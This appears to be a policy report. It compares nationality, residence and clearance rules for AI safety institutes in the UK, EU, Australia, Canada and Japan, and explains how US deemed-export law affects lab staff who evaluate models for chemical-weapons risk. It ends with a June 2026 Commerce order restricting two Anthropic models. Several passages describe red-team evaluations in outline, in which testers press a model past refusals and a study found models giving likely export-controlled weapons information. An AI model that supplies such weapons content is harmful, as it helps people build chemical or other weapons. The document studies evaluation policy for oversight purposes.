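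After five years, the Canadian, the Briton and the Chinese citizen could all apply under the more lenient of Chem-Bio's two DV standards, but the Chinese citizen would face the practical preference for UK nationals that AISI acknowledged in 2025. If the Chinese citizen was originally appointed under an aliens' certificate, the certificate would also be due for renewal then.

By the end of the tenth year, the three no longer differ on residence, but only the Briton has the nationality required for a reserved post. The Canadian could become eligible by taking British citizenship, and could keep Canadian citizenship. China does not recognize dual nationality, so the Chinese citizen would have to give up Chinese citizenship to become British.

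### Is a residence test neutral?

On its face, a residence test treats all nationalities alike. Under Cabinet Office policy, vetting should not exclude any group except people who present a risk, and officers must not let cultural bias affect their judgment.

Time spent in some countries counts for more than time spent in others. Kent Police may relax their minimum for an applicant who has lived overseas, but only if local police and security bodies can make checks equivalent to the British ones. Canada's could presumably do that. British officers are unlikely to ask China's security services to vouch for a candidate, and could not easily rely on the answer. Other employers may go further and count residence in certain countries as equal to residence in the UK. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised in June 2026 for a researcher to study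 AI-enabled hacking with government partners. Its defence and security posts typically require five to ten years of continuous residence "in the UK or a NATO country". Under that rule, the Canadian and the Briton in the example would have qualified on arrival, while the Chinese citizen would have needed five to ten years of residence first.

The Turing Institute also asked applicants for their nationality at birth and town of birth. It warned that past nationalities, foreign connections and place of birth could restrict eligibility because of conditions set by its partners. A naturalised British citizen born in Beijing might therefore be refused work that a British-born colleague can do. AISI has not published a similar list, and the Turing Institute's hacking research may be more sensitive than most of AISI's work. But AISI's application form for its Chem-Bio research scientist role asked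 whether applicants were citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. AISI did not explain the question, but the most likely reason is that citizens of those countries are easier to clear.

These differences have a reasonable security justification, since a vetting officer who cannot check ten years of someone's life knows less about them, whatever their character. Still, a residence test is close to neutral for posts that need only the BPSS and much less so for those that need DV. It is also more lenient than a citizenship rule, because a Chinese researcher can start work at AISI while building up the years of UK residence that SC requires.

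There is little evidence on refusals. In an anonymous review on Glassdoor's *Home Office Interview Questions* page, an applicant to the department, Britain's interior ministry, reported being rejected for lack of UK residency four months after applying. The applicant said officials had cited different documents, including one under which living abroad was not an automatic bar. This is a single unverified account from another department, but one would expect such confusion when a policy sets no fixed number of years of residence.

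A rejected applicant has few ways to contest such a decision. The Cabinet Office gives job candidates no vetting appeal, and they may not be told why they were refused, although they can bring a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal or seek judicial review. Existing staff and contractors can appeal within their department and then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body led by senior judges. A foreign researcher is therefore better placed if AISI first hires them into a post that needs only the BPSS and seeks SC later, because they can then appeal against a refusal as an employee.

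## The EU AI Office and other national institutes

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act. It can demand documents from AI developers, order them to correct problems and fine them. Its technical staff test models for dangerous abilities. Its employees normally have to be citizens of one of the 27 EU member states. Australia's institute advertises only for Australian citizens. Canada's government testing lab prefers citizens and permanent residents but doesn't exclude anyone else, and Japan's institute states no nationality rule for its own staff.

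### Who may work at the AI Office

The AI Office expects to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027, budget permitting, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The technical recruits would build and run evaluations of general-purpose models. The Commission wanted people who could red-team a model, interpret its internal computations, secure its weights or judge whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. All applicants, including paralegals, had to be citizens of an EU member state. They also needed thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory command of a second. An Irish citizen who spoke only English was therefore ineligible, even though English is an official EU language.

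The citizenship condition comes from the EU's general employment law and is not specific to AI. It already applied in an earlier AI Office hiring round recorded by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EPP Group's *Expert on Artificial Intelligence*, a job notice from the main center-right group in the European Parliament, cites Article 12(2) of the EU's conditions of employment for the same requirement. The AI Office also hires "temporary agents", who must meet the same condition and can be much more senior than contract staff. A notice from the European Commission (2025) covered grades from AD5, the usual entry level for graduates, up to AD12.

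The same law lets the authority that signs the contract make an exception for someone from outside the EU. It does not have to show that no European is available, whereas a US agency hiring a foreigner must show that no American is. But exceptions can provoke political opposition. In July 2023 the European Commission opened the post of chief economist in its competition department to non-EU nationals and chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist at Yale. President Macron of France and many members of the European Parliament objected, partly because she had advised large US technology companies, and she withdrew about a week later. The AI Office supervises some of the same companies, so an American hired to test their models might meet similar objections. The Commission did not offer an exception in its 2026 call.

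EU law deals with divided loyalties mainly through duties that apply after hiring. The European Union's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC), laying down the Staff Regulations* (1962) bars officials from taking instructions from any government, including their own. Candidates must also declare on a form any personal interest that could impair their independence, and the institution must check for such interests before appointing them. The AI Office's contract posts also carry conflict-of-interest rules. The form may reveal shares in an AI company, but it depends on the candidate's honesty, so it would not catch an agent of a foreign state who left things out.

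### When the work needs a clearance

The European Commission did not list a security clearance among the conditions for the 40 posts. Applicants must provide character references, but the call set no minimum period of residence and did not mention a background investigation.

Staff need a clearance to handle EU classified information above the lowest level. The four levels run from RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED to TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET. Under the Commission's 2015 security rules, staff may see RESTRICTED material once they have a need to know and a security briefing. From the second level, CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL, they also need a security authorisation. The Commission cannot investigate people's backgrounds as a national intelligence service can, so it asks the security authority of the person's own country to do it. The Finnish authorities would therefore vet a Finn and the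 Portuguese authorities a Portuguese colleague, even if both read the same files. An American hired under an exception would have no such authority within the EU, which presumably makes a clearance much harder to arrange.

Much of what the AI Office handles is probably not classified. Classification protects information whose disclosure would harm the EU or its member states. A developer's test results and technical documents are usually trade secrets, which Commission staff must keep confidential whether or not they hold a clearance. An evaluator could therefore study an unreleased model without a clearance, but would probably need one to see a member state's intelligence about hackers.

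### A passport from any of 27 countries

About 450 million people live in the EU, and most are citizens of a member state, so the AI Office can recruit from more citizens than the US government can, and from many times more than Australia's government can. An evaluator from Estonia competes on the same terms as one from France. The European Commission (2026) encouraged applications from 14 countries with too few nationals on its staff, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but it promised to hire on merit and reserved no posts by nationality.

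The rule also suits Europeans who have moved abroad. A Dane who has spent fifteen years at a Californian AI company is as eligible as one who never left Copenhagen, and doesn't face the wait that a returning Briton can face for British vetting.

The EU citizenship requirement nevertheless excludes British and Swiss citizens, although London and Zurich are two of the main centers of European AI research. It also excludes foreigners who live in the EU, however long they have been there. A Chinese researcher with permanent residence in Germany could do the work for a company in Berlin but could not normally do it as an employee of the AI Office.

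That researcher could become eligible by naturalising, but unlike in a single country, the rules depend on where in the EU they live. Each member state decides who becomes its citizen, and the others have to accept the result. Germany usually requires five years of residence and Austria ten, so two foreigners who came to Europe on the same day may become eligible for the same job in Brussels five years apart. Requiring EU citizenship is therefore a rather arbitrary security measure, because a person's citizenship is little evidence of how well anyone has checked them.

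### Australia: citizens only, with two waivers

In January 2026, Australia advertised for the founding researchers of its AI Safety Institute, who would assess advanced models for risks such as weapons misuse, hacking and loss of human control. According to a job-board copy of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Ai safety research scientist* (2026), they had to be Australian citizens and able to obtain a Baseline security clearance, or a higher one if the work required it. Unlike NIST's cyber and chemical-biological leads, they did not need to hold a clearance already.

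The law is more flexible than the notice. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Citizenship in the APS*, an agency head may waive the citizenship requirement where he or she considers it appropriate. The waiver can be temporary, with a deadline for becoming a citizen, or open-ended, in which case the Commission encourages the agency to assess the risk and perhaps limit the person's duties. The agency head may also consider whether an Australian could fill the job. Someone on a temporary visa should get a contract no longer than the visa, and no sponsorship scheme covers the whole public service.

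A foreigner would then need a second waiver for the clearance. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, requires citizenship and a "checkable background", meaning one its officers can verify. The sponsoring department can waive either requirement, but only for an exceptional business need and after a risk assessment. AGSVA's *Employment screening* gives examples of when this might be justified: the person is necessary to a critical objective, no citizen can do the job, and the department cannot redesign it to avoid classified material. Few AI evaluators would pass all of these tests. A department could often give a foreign evaluator the unclassified part of the work, and that would be a reason to refuse the waiver.

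A Baseline clearance gives access to material classified up to PROTECTED, the level below SECRET, according to AGSVA (2025). Access to SECRET material requires Negative Vetting Level 1, and TOP SECRET requires Level 2. Positive Vetting also covers the most tightly restricted TOP SECRET material. The institute's notice gave no minimum period of residence, but DSTG, the Australian defence department's science agency, asks for five years of residence in Australia or five years of checkable background for Baseline (*Employment eligibility requirements*).

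### Canada: a preference rather than a ban

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, also the abbreviation of the US body's former name) funds a testing laboratory at the National Research Council, the government's main research organization. In the spring of 2026, the Council advertised for a head of the lab, in *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, and for an engineer to run large evaluations of advanced models, in *AI Evaluation Specialist (CS-2)*. In both notices, it promised "preference" to Canadian citizens and permanent residents.

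Under a preference for citizens and permanent residents, someone who is neither can still get the job, although they would presumably need to be clearly better than the Canadian candidates, or the only suitable one, and would need permission to work in Canada. The preference also treats permanent residents the same as citizens, which neither Australia nor the EU does. Language may exclude more people than nationality does from the job of lab head, which requires both English and French. The evaluation specialist needs only English.

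Both jobs require Reliability Status, the basic level of Canadian government screening, for which officials verify five years of a person's background. The notices do not say the candidate must have spent those years in Canada. National Research Council Canada requires a higher level, Secret clearance, for its *AI/ML Researcher for Autonomous Aerial Systems*, who works on AI that flies aircraft, apparently because it considers that work more sensitive than testing other people's models.

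The institute is in a different part of government, the industry department, which may be stricter. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2026) advertised for a student with an interest in AI policy and required Canadian citizenship and either Reliability Status or a Secret clearance. The student would not have worked for the institute, so the notice is only weak evidence of how the institute hires. Still, it is odd that a student helping with AI in government had to be a citizen when the head of the safety lab did not.

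### Japan: the employer is not a ministry

Japan's AI Safety Institute brings together five public research bodies and 12 ministries and agencies, including the defence ministry and the police. Its secretariat had 35 staff, 20 of them full-time, according to AISI Japan's *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), a guide to hiring and secondment. The staff are employees of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public corporation whose staff are not civil servants.

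Because of this legal detail, foreigners may be able to do technical work for Japan's AI Safety Institute but not the paperwork for the committee that discusses it. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *任期付職員の募集について* (2025) advertised a civil service job helping to organise meetings and events connected with the institute, and people without Japanese nationality could not apply. IPA's rules for hiring AI specialists to the institute, *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構特定任期付職員（AIセーフティ・インスティテュート専門職）に関する規程* (2026), contain no such condition. They took effect in March and allow IPA to appoint people with advanced expertise for up to five years, at salaries from 9 million to about 20.6 million yen.

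Neither IPA document mentions a clearance or a period of residence, but individual vacancies could add conditions. The lack of any mention is also weaker evidence that foreigners are eligible than the UK AISI's explicit statement that it can hire almost any nationality. The guide is in Japanese and calls for skill in writing guidelines and teaching materials, so language is probably a bigger obstacle than nationality for most foreign researchers.

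### How outsiders take part

Secondment, in which an employer lends out its staff, gives an outsider the most access. Japanese companies can second people to AISI Japan full-time, or for two or three days a week if they are highly specialised staff. Full-time secondees become core members of a team, and the institute states no nationality condition for them. Once a month they return to their company to report and hear what it needs. They may share recent information where their duty of confidentiality allows, and the company may not bid for contracts on projects they handle. The arrangement helps the institute recruit, but it relies on secondees to judge what they may tell their employers.

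The EU uses secondment more narrowly. "Seconded national experts" work in the Commission while still employed by their home organisation, usually a government. The standard form has boxes for opening a post to Norway, Switzerland and other non-EU countries, but the European Commission (2024) left them empty for a digital policy specialist at the AI Office. In Australia, a visiting official from an allied country could have more access than most foreigners, because AGSVA accepts foreign clearances that Australia recognises under an information-security agreement. For example, a British tester with a suitable clearance might see classified Australian material that an Australian permanent resident could not.

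Citizenship rules can apply to contractors too. A recruiter's notice, *Cyber Security Architect* (2025), advertised a contract post in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which now houses Australia's AI safety institute. The notice excluded permanent residents and people on work visas.

Tenders are more open because the government buys a result from an organization and does not employ the people who produce it. In 2025 the AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help in assessing risks from general-purpose models, including weapons misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under EU procurement rules, eligibility generally depends on where a bidder is established, not on its employees' citizenship. A Chinese or American researcher at a Paris nonprofit could therefore design an evaluation for the AI Office, even though the office's hiring rules would prevent them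 from running it as an employee. They would see only what the contract required, and they would need a clearance if the contract involved classified content.

The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can obtain access to the model through an API (a connection that lets outside software query it) or other technical means, including the source code. It may choose the experts from a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Most places on the panel are for Europeans, but a minority are open to people from elsewhere. An outside expert could in principle have as much access to a model as a member of staff. Japan's institute also appoints individual experts, whom it pays by the hour, and lets others join its working groups unpaid.

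Research partners often have looser hiring rules than the institutes they help. Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* lists CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, as technical partners. CSIRO's *AI Governance Officer* role was open to New Zealanders and Australian permanent residents, subject to a police check. Researchers outside the institute have contributed to its joint tests with other countries, which covered how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or commit fraud. CSIRO staff can work on such projects without joining the institute, but their jobs don't entitle them to see the Signals Directorate's intelligence.

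In Japan, the research institute NICT is one of the five public bodies behind the AI Safety Institute. NICT has advertised in English for an AI researcher, listing expertise in AI safety as an advantage. Its cybersecurity laboratory employs foreigners, and in *サイバーセキュリティ研究に関する研究連携推進業務* NICT sought an administrator to help those who struggle with Japanese and to handle export-control compliance. In Canada, the research charity CIFAR funds university projects for the country's AI safety institute, which gives foreign students and postdocs a way to contribute. They work with whatever models and data their university can obtain, and a grant does not in itself give them access to government files.

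| Body | Citizenship | Residence | Clearance | Routes for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Any EU member state; exceptions possible | None stated | None listed; required for EU CONFIDENTIAL and above | Tenders, independent experts, scientific panel |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Australian; agency head may waive | None stated, but background must be checkable | Baseline or higher | CSIRO, joint tests, recognised foreign clearance |
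| Canada's AI Safety Lab | Preference for citizens and permanent residents | None stated; five-year background check | Reliability Status | Employment if no preferred candidate is suitable; university projects |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | None stated for IPA staff; Japanese for the related Cabinet Office post | None stated | None stated | Secondment, expert appointments, working groups, NICT |

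## The US deemed-export rule and a lab's safety staff

An American AI company can hire anyone with the right to work in the United States, but export law may limit what it can show them. Most of these limits come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most of the EAR concern things that leave the country, but the deemed-export rule concerns foreigners who are already in the United States.

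### How the rule works

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company makes a deemed export when it releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people cannot easily read.

"Technology" means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive goods, software and materials, and the controls apply to information "required" for the items on it, according to Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions* for its researchers. Explaining to a foreign colleague how to build a listed fermentor might count as sharing controlled technology, but showing them how to run it does not, because merely operating a machine is not "use" in the EAR's sense.

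A release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology, or hears or reads about it. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* makes no exception for informal talk, so a conversation in the office canteen can be an export. Using a password or decryption key to give someone a controlled file takes the same permission as handing over the file itself. The mere opportunity to look is not enough, though. In 2016 BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

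The rule applies only to foreign persons, a category that excludes US permanent residents and refugees but includes people on work visas. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe this as a general policy. For example, an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada is treated as Canadian.

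The employer then checks whether that technology needs a license for that country, and often it doesn't. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* classifies everything subject to the EAR but not on the Control List as EAR99, which rarely needs a license. The main exceptions concern embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and dangerous uses. For example, even an unlisted item needs a license if the exporter knows that someone will use it to make chemical or biological weapons. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls* notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use, and that an exporter cannot avoid the license requirement by deliberately not finding out.

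### Published information and fundamental research

The EAR do not apply to published information, which includes books, open websites and anything else available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. They also exempt patents and the content of university catalog courses. A researcher can send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or conference organizers if the aim is to publish it. A safety team writing an open paper can therefore share the draft with a colleague in Beijing.

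A second exclusion covers the results of fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not controlled technology that someone supplies for the research. It still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own trade secrets or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. But a result becomes subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep it to itself.

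A project can also lose this protection by excluding foreigners. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* lists as one condition that researchers have not accepted citizenship-based restrictions on who may join the team. The exclusion makes such a restriction unnecessary, and a university group that agreed to one out of caution might lose the exclusion.

Neither exclusion helps much with dangerous-capability tests inside a company, because confidential test results generally do not qualify, as *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out. If testers find that a model can explain how to make a toxin, the responsible course is to withhold the transcript, but withholding it makes it subject to export law.

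### Model weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

For a few months in 2025, the US government specifically controlled exports of model weights. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last week in office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also added an entry to the Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not released the weights) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Sending such weights to any country required a license, which BIS would normally grant to companies based in the United States or 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse to everyone else.

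The control did not cover open-weight models, since anyone can download them. It also excluded closed models that took less computation to train than a developer would need to match the best open model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. A closed model built on an open one came under the control only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

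BIS exempted most foreign employees from the weight control. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) exempts deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of any nationality at companies based in the United States or the 18 partners. The EAR define such employees, roughly, as people employed for at least a year and some long-term contractors. A Chinese interpretability researcher on Anthropic's permanent staff could have worked directly with the weights without a license, but a Chinese student there on a three-month fellowship probably would have needed one.

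The rule never came into full operation. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, but two days before that the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May, found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not followed the procedure for removing it, although lawyers often describe it as rescinded. GAO also decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

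BIS tried to make the rescission formal. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* still found no formal rescission as of mid-2026.

Without an enforced list entry, a lab has to rely on general principles, which are open to argument. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* notes that an AI model may count as either software or technology. The difference matters to foreign staff because the deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code. If model weights are software, they look more like object code than source code, since nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. BIS classified weights as technology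 in 2025, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself".

Model weights that are not on an enforced control list normally need no license. But BIS can quickly impose a license requirement on a particular company, without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) notes that dropping the Diffusion Rule left intact BIS's underlying legal powers under the 2018 Act and the EAR.

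### Does using a model release it?

Few safety staff handle weights. Most type questions into a model and read its answers, which do not show them the weights, architecture or code. It is doubtful whether this releases the model to them. Calling it a release would be "a considerable stretch", according to the Harvard Law Review, since BIS has long regarded cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that the EAR does not already clearly cover such use.

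BIS exempts object code even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. This weakens the government's best reply, which is that a model's answers can give away the model because a rival can train an imitation on them (a technique called distillation). When BIS nevertheless required a license for access to Anthropic's models, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called that position novel.

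### When the answer is the export

A stronger argument is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology, because the EAR define technology by its content, not by who wrote it. If a method for producing a listed toxin is controlled when a chemist writes it down, it is also controlled when a model generates it. On this view, an American lab makes a deemed export whenever a foreign employee in its San Francisco office gets such an answer from a model, whatever the model's own legal status.

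The Law Reform Institute, a nonprofit, asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment, with help from an expert who used to classify military items for the State Department. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that every model gave information that would probably count as export-controlled in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards.

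This was a proof of concept, and the Institute did not build a way to check whether the answers were accurate. It also withheld the categories, understandably, because naming them would help people misuse the models, so outsiders cannot check its classifications. The Institute's own lawyers are also among the main advocates of the legal argument. Still, the control list covers so much engineering that it would be surprising if a model with extensive engineering knowledge never produced anything on it.

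Models learn largely from public text, so their answers are often already published and therefore exempt. But a model can combine scattered facts into a procedure that nobody has published, and a reply to one user is not itself a publication. Labs also train on private data, so a reply might include material the developer never put on a public website.

The outputs argument applies only to particular answers a model has given. BIS has said that potential access is not a release, and Harvard Law Review takes the view that a lab would be controlling only potential access if it banned all use of a model because the model might produce controlled information. Rozenshtein says only that the definition of technology "arguably" covers outputs. A lab is therefore in a fairly strong position if it lets a Chinese engineer use an unreleased model to fix software, but in a much weaker one if the engineer's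 job is to get weapons information out of the model.

### The arms rules

The EAR are the more lenient of the two main sets of US export rules. The other set, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covers military items on the US Munitions List, including chemical and biological warfare agents. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the ITAR. "Technical data" is the ITAR term for what the EAR define as "technology", and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export under the ITAR too.

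Two differences matter most to a lab. First, the EAR allow many releases to citizens of friendly countries without a license, whereas the ITAR require permission for almost any release to a foreign person. Second, DDTC has a general policy of refusing applications for countries under a US arms embargo, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*. China is under such an embargo, so a lab can apply to show a Chinese employee technical data, but DDTC will probably refuse.

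The second difference is how the ITAR assign nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR count only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* adds that DDTC looks at country of birth, which the regulation does not mention.

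A lab cannot always tell in advance which export rules will cover a model's answer. The EAR do not apply to items that the State Department exclusively controls under the ITAR, so the same information does not fall under both. Which regime applies depends on the content of the answer, which the lab does not have until the model responds. An expert may then need hours to classify it. The exclusions also differ. Information on an open website is normally exempt from the EAR, but it may not qualify for the ITAR's "public domain" exclusion, which lists particular channels such as bookshops and public libraries. Nuclear evaluations may also involve the separate export rules of the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

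### One evaluation, four testers

A San Francisco lab has hired the Chinese graduate whom CAISSI turned away, who has an H-1B visa. A manager asks the graduate to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The graduate will read questions and reference answers written by the lab's chemists, put the questions to the model, keep trying when it refuses, and write up its responses.

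The graduate is a foreign person, and the relevant country under the rule is China. Controlled information could reach the graduate through the reference answers, the model or a colleague's report on an earlier test. The chemists' reference answers are the easiest to handle, because the lab can have them classified for export control before anyone else reads them. Some may be exempt because they come straight from textbooks, while others may describe unpublished methods.

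The model's answers are harder to classify in advance, because the purpose of the test is to find out what the model will say. If a tester asks about precursor chemicals, many of which have ordinary industrial uses, the answer may contain technology on the Commerce Control List, and the lab would need a BIS license to show it to a Chinese citizen. If the next question is about turning the precursor into a nerve agent, the answer may be ITAR technical data, which the lab probably couldn't get a license to share. The model might also refuse both questions or get the chemistry wrong, in which case there may be nothing to control.

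A cautious lab would therefore keep the graduate off this evaluation. Just Security reaches the same conclusion for certain tests designed to elicit weapons information, but not for access to models in general. The graduate could still write the software that runs the tests, try it on harmless chemistry questions and analyze the scores, while a US person read the transcripts. This arrangement is workable but slow, because testers learn how to press a model partly by reading its refusals in the transcripts.

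With a green card, the same graduate would be a US person under both sets of rules and could run the whole evaluation. This would take effect the day the card was granted, even though the graduate's relatives in China, finances and loyalties would not have changed.

The EAR and the ITAR treat a second citizenship differently. A Chinese citizen who naturalized in Canada before moving to San Francisco would normally have lost Chinese citizenship, and the EAR treat this person as Canadian. Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports, and many releases of listed technology to citizens of member countries need no license. The ITAR also count former citizenships, so a release to this person is an export to both China and Canada, and on its face the policy of denial applies. For someone who holds two foreign citizenships at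 once, the EAR use the later one. A Canadian who later obtained permanent residency in China would likewise count as Chinese under the EAR.

The simplest foreign case is someone who has only ever been Canadian. The lab would often need no BIS license for the precursor answers. It would still need DDTC's permission for the nerve-agent answers, but it could at least apply with some hope of success. The ITAR exempt some transfers to Canadians, but the exemption excludes information about biological agents, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. Chemical agents are in the same Munitions List category, so the exemption probably does not help here either.

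| Tester | Country under the EAR | BIS license for listed chemical technology | ITAR technical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen, H-1B visa | China | Required | Policy of denial |
| Chinese citizen, green card | None: a US person | Not required | No license required |
| Canadian citizen, formerly Chinese | Canada | Often not required | China also counts; policy of denial |
| Canadian citizen from birth | Canada | Often not required | License required, but obtainable |

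The deemed-export rule rests on the assumption that what a person learns may reach their country. This makes good sense for missile guidance or chip manufacturing, where the Chinese government would gain from American know-how, but less sense for a basic chemical-weapons test. A country with China's chemical industry presumably knows how to make nerve agents already. The main worry behind such tests is terrorists and lone attackers, and neither citizenship nor a green card is good evidence that someone isn't one.

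### Licenses, penalties and visa petitions

A deemed-export application to BIS covers one foreign person. The employer includes the person's resume, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. BIS can attach conditions, such as following a technology control plan (written procedures for limiting and logging access). Until BIS decides, the employer has to keep the person away from the controlled work. There are license exceptions for citizens of some partner countries, but Just Security notes that there is no comparable exception for Chinese citizens.

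Initial approval from either agency can take a month or more, but competition pushes labs to finish evaluations within weeks, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. A team with several foreign members may need several approvals from two agencies. The delay need not recur with every model, because both agencies can issue authorizations that last for years and cover repeated transfers to named people. But the application has to describe the technology, which is difficult when a model has not yet produced it.

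The same problem arises with outside testers. One exception lets companies share controlled technology with a foreign government agency that works with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefense. This might cover some transfers to the UK AISI, but the institute employs people of many nationalities. A British official who passed the material to a Chinese colleague in London could be making a "deemed reexport", which may need its own license.

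*Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) puts the maximum civil fine at about $374,000 per violation under the EAR, or more for some large transactions, and over $1.2 million under the ITAR. Civil liability is strict, so a company can be fined even if it did not know it was exporting anything. Willful violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and the government can bar an offender from exporting. Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over violations that included unauthorized transfers of defense data to foreign persons. None of the cases Upadhyay lists involved an AI evaluation, so labs have little idea how strictly the agencies would treat one.

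When an employer petitions for an H-1B worker on Form I-129, it must certify either that it needs no export license for the technology the worker will receive or that it will get one before giving the worker access. A lab that certifies it needs no license for a chemical-risk evaluator is making a claim to the government about what its models will output. If that claim is wrong, the form is evidence that the lab either misjudged the question or never considered it. The deemed-export rule also applies to recent graduates working on student visas, although their employers file no such petition.

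The EAR can also create legal risk for US citizens. A separate provision forbids US persons from supporting the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world, including through services they know "may assist or benefit" it. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not apply to a good-faith tester who gets a model to describe a dangerous modification of a pathogen, but BIS has not confirmed that. A US-only team would therefore avoid the deemed-export problem but still face some legal risk.

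In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed that BIS and DDTC issue general authorizations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or confirm that companies do not need them (Lehane, 2025). Vetted staff could then take part without individual licenses. Bloomfield and colleagues want narrower exceptions for approved organizations that screen their staff, keep records for inspection and accept audits. These exceptions would perhaps be limited to foreigners from low-risk countries, in which case they would help Canadian and British testers but not Chinese ones.

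Export law also gives companies a reason to run these tests before release, because a developer may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users. A general authorization for testers would preserve that incentive, because it would not change the liability for public releases. But the labs, rather than the government, would then decide which foreigners are safe, and the labs' vetting is weaker.

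Until the agencies act, the simplest way for a lab to comply is to accept only US persons, as OpenAI did for its biological-risk post, though this risks discrimination claims. This policy hurts Canadians more than the EAR do, because the EAR often allow them to do the work without a license.

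## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign person use its two newest AI models. The order applied to customers abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30. Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

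### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, which helps companies and agencies fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. If a user asked for help with hacking, an older and weaker model answered instead.

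Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Executives had less than 90 minutes to remove the models, according to NDTV, which cited the New York Times. The letter was an is-informed letter, a tool Commerce had used fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. It required a license to send either model to any country or to release it to a foreign person anywhere, and it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", Gizmodo reported.

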